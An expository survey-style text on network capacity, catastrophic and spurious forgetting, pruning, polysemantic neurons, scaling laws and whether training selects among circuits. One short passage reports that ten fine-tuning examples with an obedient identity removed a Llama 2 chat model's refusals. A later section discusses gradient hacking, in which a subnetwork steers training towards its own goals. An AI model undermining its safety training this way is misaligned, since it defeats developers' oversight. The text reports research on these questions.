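Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, distinguish three ways a network can lose a feature. The feature's direction can turn towards those of other features. Its vector can shrink, which they call fading. The feature can also move while later layers keep reading its old direction. In this last case, the information is still there, and adjusting the readout can restore the skill.

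They analysed a model in which each feature i has a vector φᵢ and the output is a readout w applied to the sum of the active features' vectors. The average change in a feature's vector during a step on a new task is

Δφᵢ = −η(Σⱼ γⱼsᵢⱼ − βᵢ)w.

Here η is the learning rate, and γⱼ measures how strongly the readout uses feature j. The term sᵢⱼ is the average product of the activations of features i and j on the new task, and βᵢ is the average product of feature i's activation and the target.

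If a feature is never active in the new task, sᵢⱼ and βᵢ are zero and its vector doesn't change, however crowded the layer is. The features most at risk of being forgotten are active in the new task but useless or misleading for it. In the two-weight example, the first input is present in task B, but its β is zero because the target is zero, and training on B halves its weight.

Experiments with known features agreed with the analysis. Networks forgot most when all features were active in every task but each task's answers depended on only some of them. They forgot more when each task had more readouts, because fewer directions were then unused by any readout. A shortage of dimensions does contribute to this effect. But adding linear layers also made forgetting worse, even though the deeper networks had more weights for the same tasks and could compute the same functions.

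Masip and colleagues then trained a vision transformer on five pairs of image classes, one pair after another, with a separate output layer for each pair. They tracked the five most important features of each task with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared by several versions of a model. As accuracy on old tasks fell, the feature vectors shrank, but the overlap between their directions stayed largely stable.

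Masip and colleagues rebuilt each output layer to match the features' new directions. This restored accuracy on the first task, which shared features with the second, but helped little with the others, so fading was probably the main cause of the forgetting. They describe fading as the model reallocating capacity to newer tasks. But by their own analysis, updates for a new task or weight decay can also shrink a feature's vector, even if no other feature needs the space.

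The vision experiment was small, and a crosscoder recovers features only approximately. Overlap was higher when all the classes shared one output layer. So how much overlap matters depends on how the tasks are set up, and neither study supports using overlap alone to predict what a network will forget.

### Skills that return

A network that fails at an old task may still hold the knowledge needed for it. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), Zheng, Cai and colleagues trained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the original questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

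To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. One person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so the retraining could not have taught the model the answers for the other half. Accuracy on that half returned to nearly 100% when they retrained the model from 150 steps into the new task, and to 96% when they retrained it from the end of the task. The new task had mostly disrupted the model's use of its knowledge, and at most a few per cent of the facts seem to have been lost.

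The same seems to happen to safety training. After fine-tuning on ten examples that gave it an obedient new identity, a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters no longer refused any of the harmful requests in a standard test. Training it on ten examples of refusals brought its score back to about 99%. This is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the biography results, because a model might learn a general tendency to refuse from a few examples.

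Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* that a transformer recovered some forgotten facts without seeing any old examples again. They first trained it on facts about two groups of invented people, A and B, with each group's answers drawn from a different half of a list of possible answers. They then trained it on new people whose answers came only from B's half. Recall of A's facts collapsed, partly returned as training on the new people continued, and later declined slowly.

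The collapse comes from what the new facts have in common. Questions about all the people have the same form, so an early update that makes the new answers more likely shifts the activations for everyone in the same direction. The answers in A's half then become less likely than the new ones, although the activations for A's people still differ from one another as before. The model's normalisation layer keeps the activations at a fixed overall size, so a large common shift also weakens the signal that tells people apart. Once the model has learned the new people individually, its answers depend on that signal, and training reduces the shift again.

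Palit and colleagues tested this by subtracting the average change in the model's scores for A's facts. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline. They then fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on new facts. Removing the strongest direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

Old facts don't always return by themselves, however. In OLMo 2, they recovered during training when the new facts were about invented people with random attributes, but not when the new facts were about real products and their makers. The kind of product gives a clue to the maker, so the common shift remained useful for the new facts and training kept it. The slow decline lasts longer and comes from small changes specific to each fact. It doesn't prove that the model was full, because training without old examples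 would let such changes build up even in a network with room for everything.

### Two ways to learn the same task

Developers can fine-tune a model by supervised training on example answers or by reinforcement learning on the model's own answers. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared the two methods by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, science questions and software tool use, and a larger model on a robot task. At equal skill on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all of their earlier abilities, while supervised training led to substantial forgetting. Both methods started from the same network, so it evidently had room for the new task alongside the old abilities.

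Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model's answers. Suppose a model is asked for any even digit, and currently answers 4 with probability 0.6, 8 with probability 0.2 and 9 with probability 0.2. The closest distribution with only correct answers gives 4 with probability 0.75 and 8 with probability 0.25, which moves 0.2 of the probability. Supervised training on examples where the answer is always 8 would move 0.8 of it and make the model no more accurate than the closest distribution would. Reinforcement learning tends towards the closer solution because it only strengthens answers that the model already gives.

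The size of this shift on the new task, measured by KL divergence, explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in the language models. Changes in the weights or activations predicted forgetting much less well. When Shenfeld and colleagues trained the small network on supervised labels chosen to minimize the shift, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. They don't settle why a larger shift causes more forgetting, but suggest interference between representations and limits on capacity as possible reasons.

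### When a model is full

Forgetting reflects a lack of room when no setting of a network's weights would let it do both tasks as well as separate networks could. Marek and colleagues came closest to showing this in a language model. They trained models with 6 million parameters on mixtures of English and Spanish until the models stopped improving. None reached a low loss in both languages, and mixtures that lowered the loss in one raised it in the other. At 2 to 4 bits per parameter, a model this size can store at most 24 million bits, but it was trained on 100 billion tokens.

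The team then fine-tuned English models of this size on Spanish, using replay. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English, but one trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish only by getting worse at English.

When the replay penalty was weak, every model reached the target for Spanish but forgot a lot of English. With a strong penalty, the small and heavily trained models kept their English but did not reach the Spanish target within 100 passes through the data. These models could learn Spanish or keep their English, so neither an inability to learn nor a lack of English replay explains why they failed to do both. Larger models also forgot less than smaller ones with the same loss before fine-tuning.

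Even in these experiments, replay usually made more difference than size. Most of the models had no more than 46 million parameters, and the team did not measure how much information they held. Long training may also make a model easier to damage for reasons unrelated to how full it is. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) changed only the pretraining method, favouring weights that can be disturbed with little rise in loss. The resulting models forgot less for the same amount of new learning, although their loss before fine-tuning was no better. But small commercial models sometimes train on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, according to Marek and colleagues, so some models in use may well be close to full.

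A network can also run short of usable room even when it has enough in principle. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image classifiers first on pictures with random labels, then on pictures with correct ones. These networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had started with correct labels, even after much longer training on the second task. The early training still reduced accuracy after the networks had largely forgotten the random labels. The accuracy gap nearly vanished in wide networks, which also reused fewer of the neurons that had been most active during training on random labels.

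Harwani and Zheng found a similar gap in language models with up to 1 billion parameters. Models trained on code, mathematics, German or Finnish for the first half of training were worse at English than models trained on English throughout. Part of this gap may come from seeing less English. Without adding parameters, replacing 30% of the training updates with updates on English text from the later phase reduced the gap in every 1-billion-parameter test. It also improved the models' combined loss on English and the earlier data.

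## Evidence that large networks have room to spare

The language models that came closest to filling their capacity had 6 million parameters and had trained on thousands of tokens per parameter. Large networks usually seem to have more room to spare. Researchers have deleted most of the weights in trained image classifiers with little loss of accuracy, trained the freed weights on new tasks, and found that most neurons in a large language model have one main function. If extra capacity would barely reduce the loss in such networks, circuits can still compete to correct the same error, but they don't need to compete for capacity. Each of these results shows slack in some resource, though often not in the one that circuits need.

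### More parameters than the data require

When a network is overparameterised, many settings of its weights fit the training data equally well. In the earlier network with two weights, every point on the line w₁ = 1 solved task A, and the freedom to change w₂ made room for task B. More generally, if a network outputs a weighted sum of its inputs and has P weights and n unrelated examples to fit, its weights can move in P − n independent directions without changing its answers on those examples.

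Some of the freedom to change a real network's weights is useless for learning a new task because it leaves the outputs the same on every input. For example, we can double the weights into a ReLU neuron and halve the weights out of it, or swap two neurons along with their connections. A new task requires freedom to change the outputs on new inputs while keeping the outputs on old inputs the same.

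Image classifiers have plenty of spare capacity. In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned one of ten labels to each of 50,000 small photographs. A network with about 1.65 million parameters learned every label. Each random label contains log₂10, or about 3.3, bits of information, so all 50,000 contain about 166,000 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, the network could store 3.3 million bits, about 20 times as many.

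Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind built in 2022, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could memorise about 250 billion bits, or 0.18 bits per token. That is far too little to reproduce its training text, so by the usual definition it is not overparameterised. Language models may still have spare capacity, but we can't infer that from classifiers that could memorise their training sets many times over.

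### Pruning weights and reusing them

Pruning means deleting weights from a trained network. The best-known experiments are in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle and Carbin (2019). They trained a network, deleted the fraction of its weights closest to zero, reset the rest to their values from before training, and trained again. If each round deletes a fifth of the remaining weights, about 11% are left after ten rounds. On small image tasks, networks with less than 10 to 20% of their original weights matched the full network's accuracy in a similar number of training steps.

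When Frankle and Carbin gave the small networks new random starting values, the networks learned more slowly and ended up less accurate. The surviving connections therefore also needed lucky starting values. The hypothesis compares this to a lottery because a large network contains more possible subnetworks, so it is more likely that one of them starts well. On this account, the surplus weights were useful during training even though the finished network could do without them. In larger networks, the surviving connections had to be reset to their values from shortly after training began, because resetting them to their initial values didn't work.

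In *PackNet*, Mallya and Lazebnik (2018) reused deleted weights to learn new tasks. They started with VGG-16, a network with about 138 million parameters that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. They deleted half or three quarters of its weights, retrained the rest briefly to recover accuracy, and froze them. They then trained the freed weights on a second task and pruned again to make room for a third. The added tasks included telling apart species of birds, models of cars and kinds of flowers, and accuracy on each was close to that of a separate network.

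This is strong evidence of slack, because most of the first task's weights could be removed with little loss in performance. Training had spread the task over the whole network even though it needed only a fraction of the weights. But the spare capacity is limited. If each task keeps half of the weights still available, the first four tasks get 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6.25% of the network. Later tasks can manage with fewer new weights partly because they also use the frozen weights of earlier tasks.

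PackNet also needs a label for the current task so that it can switch off the weights added for later tasks. A language model gets no such label, so its circuits have to coexist with all the weights switched on, and noise from inactive circuits limits how many circuits can share the same neurons.

### Removing parts of a language model

Language models can often do without whole layers. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2025), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of layers from several open models and repaired the damage with a little fine-tuning. Scores on question-answering tests hardly changed until a large fraction of the layers was gone, up to half in some models. The error in predicting ordinary text rose more steadily, so judging by the test scores alone would overestimate how much of the model was unnecessary.

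Averaging over ordinary text can also hide damage. If removing some neurons raises the loss by 2 on one text in a thousand and has no effect elsewhere, the average loss rises by only 0.002. Those neurons would look almost useless, even though the model had lost a rare skill entirely.

More recent experiments choose which neurons to remove separately for each input. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. On each pass, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the experts' neurons to zero. The loss rose by only 2.9%.

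The set of neurons that matters changes from token to token, so the figure doesn't show that over nine tenths of the neurons are spare. If each token used a different 8%, with no overlap, thirteen tokens would be enough to use every neuron in the model. A neuron that one circuit leaves idle on some tokens is available to a second circuit only if the two are never active together, or if both still work despite the interference when they are.

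How much of a model can be removed also depends on how its neurons are counted. The 92.2% figure excludes an expert that is active on every token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the same model keeps about 18% of its active neurons when that expert is included, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together instead of layer by layer.

The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models needed on each token to keep loss from rising more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, to 21.5% in the largest, with 27 billion. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three dense families, by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

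Larger models therefore leave a larger share of their neurons idle on any one token but use more neurons in total. The number used keeps rising with model size, whereas we might expect it to level off if the small model already had all the neurons it could use. However, a fixed percentage rise in loss is also a stricter limit for a large model, because its loss is lower to begin with.

### What a zero weight is worth

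Weight-sparse training makes a network learn with few connections, whereas pruning starts from a network that has already learned its task. Gao and colleagues started with all the weights available and gradually lowered the number allowed to be nonzero. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero.

When researchers made a network wider while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed, its predictions improved and its circuits became easier to interpret. The extra neurons gave those weights more possible positions, and they were useful even though each neuron had fewer connections on average.

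A zero weight may still use capacity, because its position helps to specify the network's function. If one weight in a thousand is nonzero, specifying which ones takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, not counting its value. Similarly, if a tenth of the weights in a lottery ticket network survive pruning, specifying their positions takes about 4.7 bits per surviving weight. Counting only the surviving weights therefore understates how much information the smaller network holds.

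*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* found that many nonzero weights in these models have a recognisable individual function, which is far less common in dense models. This fits an idea Gao and colleagues discuss, that a dense model approximates a much larger, sparsely connected network whose circuits are not tangled. If so, the dense model would be compressed and have little room to spread its circuits out.

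The loss in performance from separating the circuits supports the same conclusion. At a fixed total size, forbidding most connections makes a model worse, which would be surprising if it had hardly needed them. But some of the loss may come from the training method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, reports that weight-sparse training takes far more computation than ordinary training, and that researchers have struggled to keep the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. A better training method might separate the circuits equally well with a smaller loss.

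### Mixed neurons without a shortage

Lecomte and colleagues (2024) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, can form by accident even when a network has enough neurons to give each feature its own. Such neurons had been among the first signs that networks might be crowded.

The toy network receives one feature at a time, encodes it in m neurons and tries to reconstruct it. A penalty on the activations favors encodings that use few neurons per feature. Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Training then strengthens each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty shrinks it at a constant rate.

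Suppose the first effect increases a weight at a rate of 0.1 times its size, and the second reduces it at a constant rate of 0.01. A weight of 0.3 then grows at a rate of 0.03 − 0.01 = 0.02, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks at a rate of 0.005. Any weight below 0.1 shrinks. As the reconstruction improves, the first effect weakens and this threshold rises, until only one neuron is left for the feature, usually the one that started with the largest weight.

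Any two features in a network with m neurons have a 1/m chance of starting with their largest weights on the same neuron. If those weights have the same sign, the features interfere and training removes one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU separates the features, so they don't interfere and both stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the collisions are harmless, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about n²/(4m).

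For 256 features, the formula predicts 64 mixed neurons in a network with 256 neurons and 4 in one with 4,096. Experiments over this range matched the formula. Every network had enough neurons to give each feature its own, but widening the network still reduced the number of mixed neurons. A fall in mixed neurons as networks grow is therefore not good evidence that the smaller networks were short of neurons.

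In the toy network, no two features ever appear on the same input. If they appeared together often enough, sharing a neuron would cause errors and training would probably separate them. Lecomte and colleagues also found that noise in the neurons can produce accidental mixing, so the activation penalty isn't the only cause.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisited a larger network, InceptionV1, in which Cammarata and Olah had first described superposition. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. When Cammarata retrained it with the same number of neurons and the same training data, but with later improvements in architecture, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. The new architecture may use its neurons more efficiently, but a shortage of neurons can't have made the original network's mixed neurons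 inevitable.

Cammarata also withdraws the original example of superposition, a car detector that seemed to spread its feature across neurons for dogs. He reports that no later neuron uses that combination, and explains the pattern as ordinary generalisation from features that cars and dogs share. This removes one of the first pieces of evidence for crowding in a real network, but doesn't affect the evidence from toy models.

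### Neurons with one main job

From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" have one main job, 7% have two related ones, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, which in this model can be positive or negative. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so a neuron that does one job when positive and another when negative is not counted as mixed.

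Many neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things turn out to respond to related ones. One neuron first learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and V-shaped flames appears to detect V-shapes.

Deciding what counts as one job takes judgement. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata's definition is too loose and that several examples still look mixed. *I Can See Everything*, a commentary from the same month, warns against comparing the 90% with the 1.7% of neurons that a 2023 OpenAI project could interpret, because they don't measure the same thing. That project studied GPT-2 XL, in which Cammarata now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random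 sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

Two other groups reached compatible results by different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as the features of a sparse autoencoder, which researchers had adopted because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examined what each neuron adds to a model's output instead of what makes it activate. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

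One example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the token "John" both for a question about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron responds to unrelated topics but does the same thing to the output each time, so both facts can use it without interfering with each other.

Shone and Dunlap also found that they usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. This could be a sign of spare capacity, since a fact that the model still gets right after losing any one neuron is stored with some redundancy. But these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, and each may also be needed for other facts. Sharing neurons among facts can be a way to save space.

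None of these results measures how much the network would gain from another neuron. Each dimension can hold a single feature while other useful features are left out for lack of room. This happened in the toy encoder with one rare task and several common ones. At width 3, each of its dimensions held a single feature, and a fourth dimension would still have lowered the loss by 0.05.

Cammarata's own experiments suggest how a network can be short of neurons even when its neurons don't mix unrelated features. Versions of the improved InceptionV1 were readable across a 300-fold range in size, but the neurons of the smaller ones covered broader concepts. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, where a large one had separate neurons for many kinds. If a network with a single car neuron has to choose between ten equally common car models, it lacks the log₂10, or about 3.3, bits needed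 to identify the right one. Because both the small and the large versions were readable, the share of readable neurons is a poor measure of how much room either had.

Even if each neuron in a model had exactly one job, the neurons might still have to share dimensions. In a transformer, the neurons of every layer add their outputs to the residual stream, a list of numbers that carries information from layer to layer. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, but its residual stream has only 1,600 dimensions, so the neurons' output directions cannot all be at right angles. By the earlier bound on overlaps, the average squared overlap between two of these directions must be at least about 0.0006, which corresponds to a typical overlap of 0.025.

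Most of these neurons are nearly inactive at any moment, which reduces the interference, but the number that matter on one token can still far exceed the number of dimensions. The largest Gemma 3 model has a residual stream with 5,376 dimensions and needs about 286,000 neurons per token, or 53 for each dimension. The smallest has 640 dimensions and needs about 22 neurons for each. These ratios aren't counts of features per dimension, because many neurons may write in similar directions and jointly represent one feature. They do show that a model can leave four fifths of its neurons idle while using all of its residual stream.

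### What another parameter is worth

Scaling laws come closer to measuring a shadow price. Huang and colleagues start from the usual form

L = L₀ + A/N^α + B/D^β,

which is the formula that Longpre and colleagues fitted, without the number of languages. L₀, written L∞ there, is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. With D fixed, one more parameter lowers the loss at a rate of αA/N^(α+1), which is the shadow price of a parameter. It falls as the model grows but never reaches zero.

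Huang and colleagues use an exponent α of 0.46 for Chinchilla, so doubling the parameters cuts the size term by about 27% (a factor of 2^(−0.46)). *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports the original fit, with an exponent of 0.34, which gives a cut of 21%. The table uses the original fit, with A = 406.4.

| Parameters | Loss due to limited size | Fall in loss from doubling the parameters | Rate of fall per extra billion parameters |
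|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.354 | 0.074 | 0.12 |
| 10 billion | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.0055 |
| 100 billion | 0.074 | 0.016 | 0.00025 |

An extra billion parameters would lower the loss almost 500 times as much in the smallest of these models as in the largest. Whether the largest has room to spare depends on how small an improvement counts as negligible. Doubling its size would lower its loss by only 0.016, which would raise the probability it gives the correct next token by about 1.6% on a typical token, but developers have paid for many such doublings.

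Some of this improvement may have nothing to do with capacity. Larger models also learn more from each example, so a smaller model might catch up with more text. Huang and colleagues separate the two possibilities by asking what loss the smaller model would reach with unlimited data. If that loss is still higher than the loss of a larger model trained on finite data, more data can't close the gap.

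By the original fit, Chinchilla's loss is about 0.247 above L₀, with 0.083 due to its limited size and 0.163 to its limited data. A smaller model with unlimited data would have only the loss due to size, and would need about 2.9 billion parameters to match Chinchilla's total. A model below this size could never match Chinchilla, however long it trained. A model with 10 billion parameters could in principle, so in that comparison Chinchilla's additional 60 billion parameters reduce the training data needed to reach this loss and don't provide room that the smaller model lacked.

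The calculation extends a fitted curve far beyond its data, and Huang and colleagues note that power laws need not hold in the limit. A power law also always implies some gain from added capacity, even if very large models would in fact gain nothing. Over the range that researchers have tested, added capacity clearly helps. Most circuits could still have all the room they need, because the gain can come from rare tasks and facts that a smaller model leaves out.

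N also counts all the parameters together, so the fit doesn't separate the benefits of adding neurons, dimensions or layers. The benefit of adding one could be close to zero while another accounts for most of the gain.

### Rounding the weights

Each weight also has a limited number of digits. Developers often round a model's weights after training to save memory, and if the model works equally well afterward, it did not need the digits it lost. With 8 bits a weight can take 256 values, and with 4 bits only 16. If the weights lie between −1 and 1 and the values are evenly spaced, rounding moves a weight by at most 0.004 with 8 bits and 0.067 with 4.

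Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, used 465 training runs to measure how much rounding a model's weights harms its performance. Models trained on more data lost more from rounding, while models with more parameters lost less. The damage could eventually outgrow the benefit of the extra data, so that further training made the rounded model worse. A large model with little training therefore has more digits to spare in its weights than a small model with a lot of training. We would expect this pattern if training gradually filled the weights with information.

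A model may be sensitive to rounding without being full. As with forgetting, long training may have made the weights easier to disturb. Training at low precision from the start helps to separate the two explanations, because the weights can then adapt to the rounding. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained this way still did worse, as though they had fewer parameters. In these models, which had up to 1.7 billion parameters, adding more weights could make up for using fewer bits in each.

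## Whether competition for room amounts to selection among circuits

In a network that is small or heavily trained, a circuit can fail because other circuits use the capacity it needs. It is tempting to conclude that training selects among circuits as nature selects among organisms, and that the survivors may be good at surviving without being good for the network. The argument has five steps:

1. Some resource in the network is contested.
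2. Circuits differ in how much of it they gain.
3. The difference depends on the circuits' own properties.
4. A circuit keeps what it gains, and the gain helps it grow later.
5. Therefore selection acts on circuits, and could favour circuits that serve themselves at the network's expense.

Circuits contest resources in some networks but not in others. The 6-million-parameter models trained on English and Spanish were short of capacity, while VGG-16 could lose half its weights and still do its first task. Differences between circuits are easier to find than contested resources. In Ding and colleagues' networks, for example, only 3 to 5 of 29 circles survived.

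### Differences that come from the circuits themselves

A tree can leave more seeds than its neighbour because it has deeper roots or because it grows in better soil. Only the first is a clear case of selection, and one of Godfrey-Smith's five parameters covers this distinction.

When circuits serve different tasks, much of the difference in whether they survive comes from the training data. In the toy encoder of Huang and colleagues, a feature's utility depends partly on how common its task is, so a developer can determine whether the feature survives by changing the mix of training data, without changing the feature itself.

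Rival circuits for the same task are a better example of selection, because they are trained on the same examples. In Varma and colleagues' account, the generalising circuit replaces the memorising one because it needs smaller weights to produce the same output, and this efficiency is a property of the circuit itself.

### How an advantage can grow

Suppose again that two circuits must together produce an output of 1, this time without weight decay. Circuit i has strength sᵢ and produces aᵢ units of output per unit of strength. The remaining error is e = 1 − a₁s₁ − a₂s₂, and the loss is ½e². If each strength is a single weight, gradient descent raises it at a rate of aᵢe, however large it is. If each strength is the product of two equal weights, as when a signal passes through two layers, the rate is 2aᵢesᵢ, so a circuit that is twice as strong grows twice as fast.

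| Starting strengths | Output per unit of strength | Final strengths with one weight each | Final strengths with two weights each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 2 and 1 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.47 and 0.07 |
| 0.01 and 0.03 | 1 and 1 | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.25 and 0.75 |

In the first row, the more efficient circuit's share of the total strength rises from 50% to 87% with products and to 66% with single weights. In the second row, the circuits are equally efficient and one has a head start. The head start almost disappears with single weights, but with products the stronger circuit is still three times as strong as the other at the end.

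The rate 2aᵢesᵢ has the same form as the replicator dynamics, in which a type grows in proportion to its size and fitness. Ordinary gradient descent can therefore produce lasting differences that depend on the circuits' own properties. But the example has no shortage of weights or neurons. Both circuits end up stronger than they began, and they stop growing because no error remains. One circuit can overtake another without any scarcity of room, as with the bacteria that Lewontin described.

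If this is all that "selection" means, training does select among circuits. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) uses the word in roughly this sense when it describes gradient descent as a selective force that amplifies weight patterns that reduce the error. Frank, an evolutionary biologist, expresses the comparison mathematically. He starts from the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, and writes the change in a set of parameters as M·f + b + ξ, where f is the slope of performance, M rescales the step, b adds effects such as momentum, and ξ is noise. The formula covers natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the version that estimates the slope from a sample of examples. It also covers Bayesian updating and Newton's method, a technique for solving equations, so a system can fit the formula without its parts having interests of their own.

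### One loss for every weight

A circuit that benefited at the network's expense would have to keep growing while making the loss worse. In *Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), the AI safety company Conjecture argues that gradient descent leaves very little scope for this. The argument concerns a hypothetical subnetwork that steers training away from reducing the loss and towards its own objective.

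At each step, gradient descent computes the slope of the total loss with respect to each weight, then changes all the weights at once. If a circuit's output raises the loss, the same step weakens the circuit, its inputs and its connections to the rest of the network, and makes later parts respond less to its output. The circuit's past usefulness has no effect on the step, which depends only on the current slopes.

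Natural selection keeps or rejects groups of changes together. Suppose a mutation changes two weights, and one change lowers the loss by 5 while the other raises it by 1. A genetic algorithm, which tests whole variants and keeps the better ones, would accept both changes because the loss falls by 4 overall. Gradient descent would move the first weight in the same direction as the mutation but the second in the opposite direction. Conjecture therefore thinks that genetic algorithms allow a kind of trade between subnetworks that gradient descent does not.

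On this view, "competition" is a loose name for one optimiser dividing up a network's capacity. The best version of Huang and colleagues' toy encoder fits this description well, since it leaves features out because doing so lowers the total loss.

The objection doesn't change the growth rates in the table, but it shows that they depend on how much each circuit reduces the error. A circuit with a negative contribution aᵢ would increase the error, and its strength would shrink at a rate proportional to the harm, with no other term in the equation that could make it grow.

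Conjecture's view comes partly from failed attempts to construct counterexamples by hand, so it is an argument about a mechanism and not a proof. It also applies to an idealised form of gradient descent, and to training examples that the network's outputs cannot influence.

### Early advantages and imperfect training

Gradient descent follows the slope at the network's current weights, so where it ends up can depend on which circuit formed first, as in gradient starvation. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) describes a similar effect with shortcuts, which are features that predict the training labels but aren't what the task is about. Networks learn the shortcuts early, and the subnetworks for the core features then fail to dominate, even though the network could have modelled those features.

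This account uses evolutionary language, but its players are the training examples, not the circuits. Each example guides the network's updates through either core or shortcut features, and its payoff is the fall in its own loss. A shortcut that persists also lowers the training loss, and the harm appears when the network is given different data. The account shows that an early advantage can last, but not that a circuit can persist by working against its training objective.

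Real training also departs from the ideal, as Conjecture acknowledges. Training estimates the slope from a limited batch of examples and stops after a limited number of steps, and these details can determine which circuits survive. When Huang and colleagues presented a rare task's examples in widely spaced bursts, narrow networks forgot most of what they had learned before the next burst arrived. But losing a skill to bad timing is different from a circuit benefiting by making the network worse.

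### When behaviour changes the data

In reinforcement learning, a network's actions affect which examples it trains on next. Shard theory's example of a student who avoids law school depends on this feedback. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed how it affects skills that share parameters.

Their simplest agent sees one of two situations and chooses one of two actions, receiving a reward of 1 if the action fits the situation. It has one parameter for each situation and a third that both share. Let J₁ and J₂ be its chances of choosing correctly in the two situations. The learning signal for each situation is proportional to J(1 − J). It is weak when J is low because the agent rarely receives the reward that would reinforce the right action. In supervised learning, where the agent is told the right action each time, the signal is proportional to 1 − J and is largest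 for the situation the agent handles worse.

Suppose J₁ is 0.1 and J₂ is 0.5. The two methods then change these chances at the following rates:

| Training method | Rate of change of J₁ | Rate of change of J₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | −0.006 | 0.103 |
| Supervised learning | 0.117 | 0.025 |

With reinforcement learning, the stronger skill improves and the weaker one gets worse, because the stronger skill dominates the shared parameter. With supervised learning, both improve and the weaker one catches up. If each situation has only its own parameter, neither skill can make the other worse.

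The agent has enough room for both skills, since some setting of its three parameters brings both chances as close to 1 as we like. The weaker skill's disadvantage is also temporary. Once the agent has mastered the stronger skill, the signal for that skill fades and the weaker one begins to improve, though slowly. With eight situations, Schaul and colleagues found that learning passed through plateaus, each taking exponentially longer to escape than the last. An early advantage can therefore last for most of a training run without any shortage of capacity.

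### A disadvantage that sustains itself

A shortage of dimensions can make the disadvantage permanent. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that has to store three features in two dimensions and chooses between two branches, S and E. On each branch, it has to handle two features together. The pair is either 1 and 3 or 2 and 3 on S, and either 1 and 3 or 1 and 2 on E.

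An agent that always chooses S can store features 1 and 2 in the same direction without error, because S never presents them together. If it then tries E, it confuses the two. In one example, S gives an average return of 0. E would give 0.5 to an agent whose features were arranged for E, but it gives −0.5 to the agent that has adapted to S. The agent therefore learns to avoid E, so it never collects the data that would make it rearrange its features.

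In this example, the outcome depends on how often the agent chooses E at the start. If the agent always adapts its representation fully to its current behaviour, the formulas give a threshold of about 44%. An agent that starts below that drifts towards S, even though the return it receives rises along the way.

Shi, Han and colleagues then trained neural networks on the task. With two dimensions, only 4 of 100 agents that initially preferred S ended up choosing E more than half the time, compared with all 100 that initially preferred E. With 64 dimensions and the same number of parameters, every agent ended up preferring E. In their simplest two-step model, agents can get trapped this way only if there are more features than dimensions.

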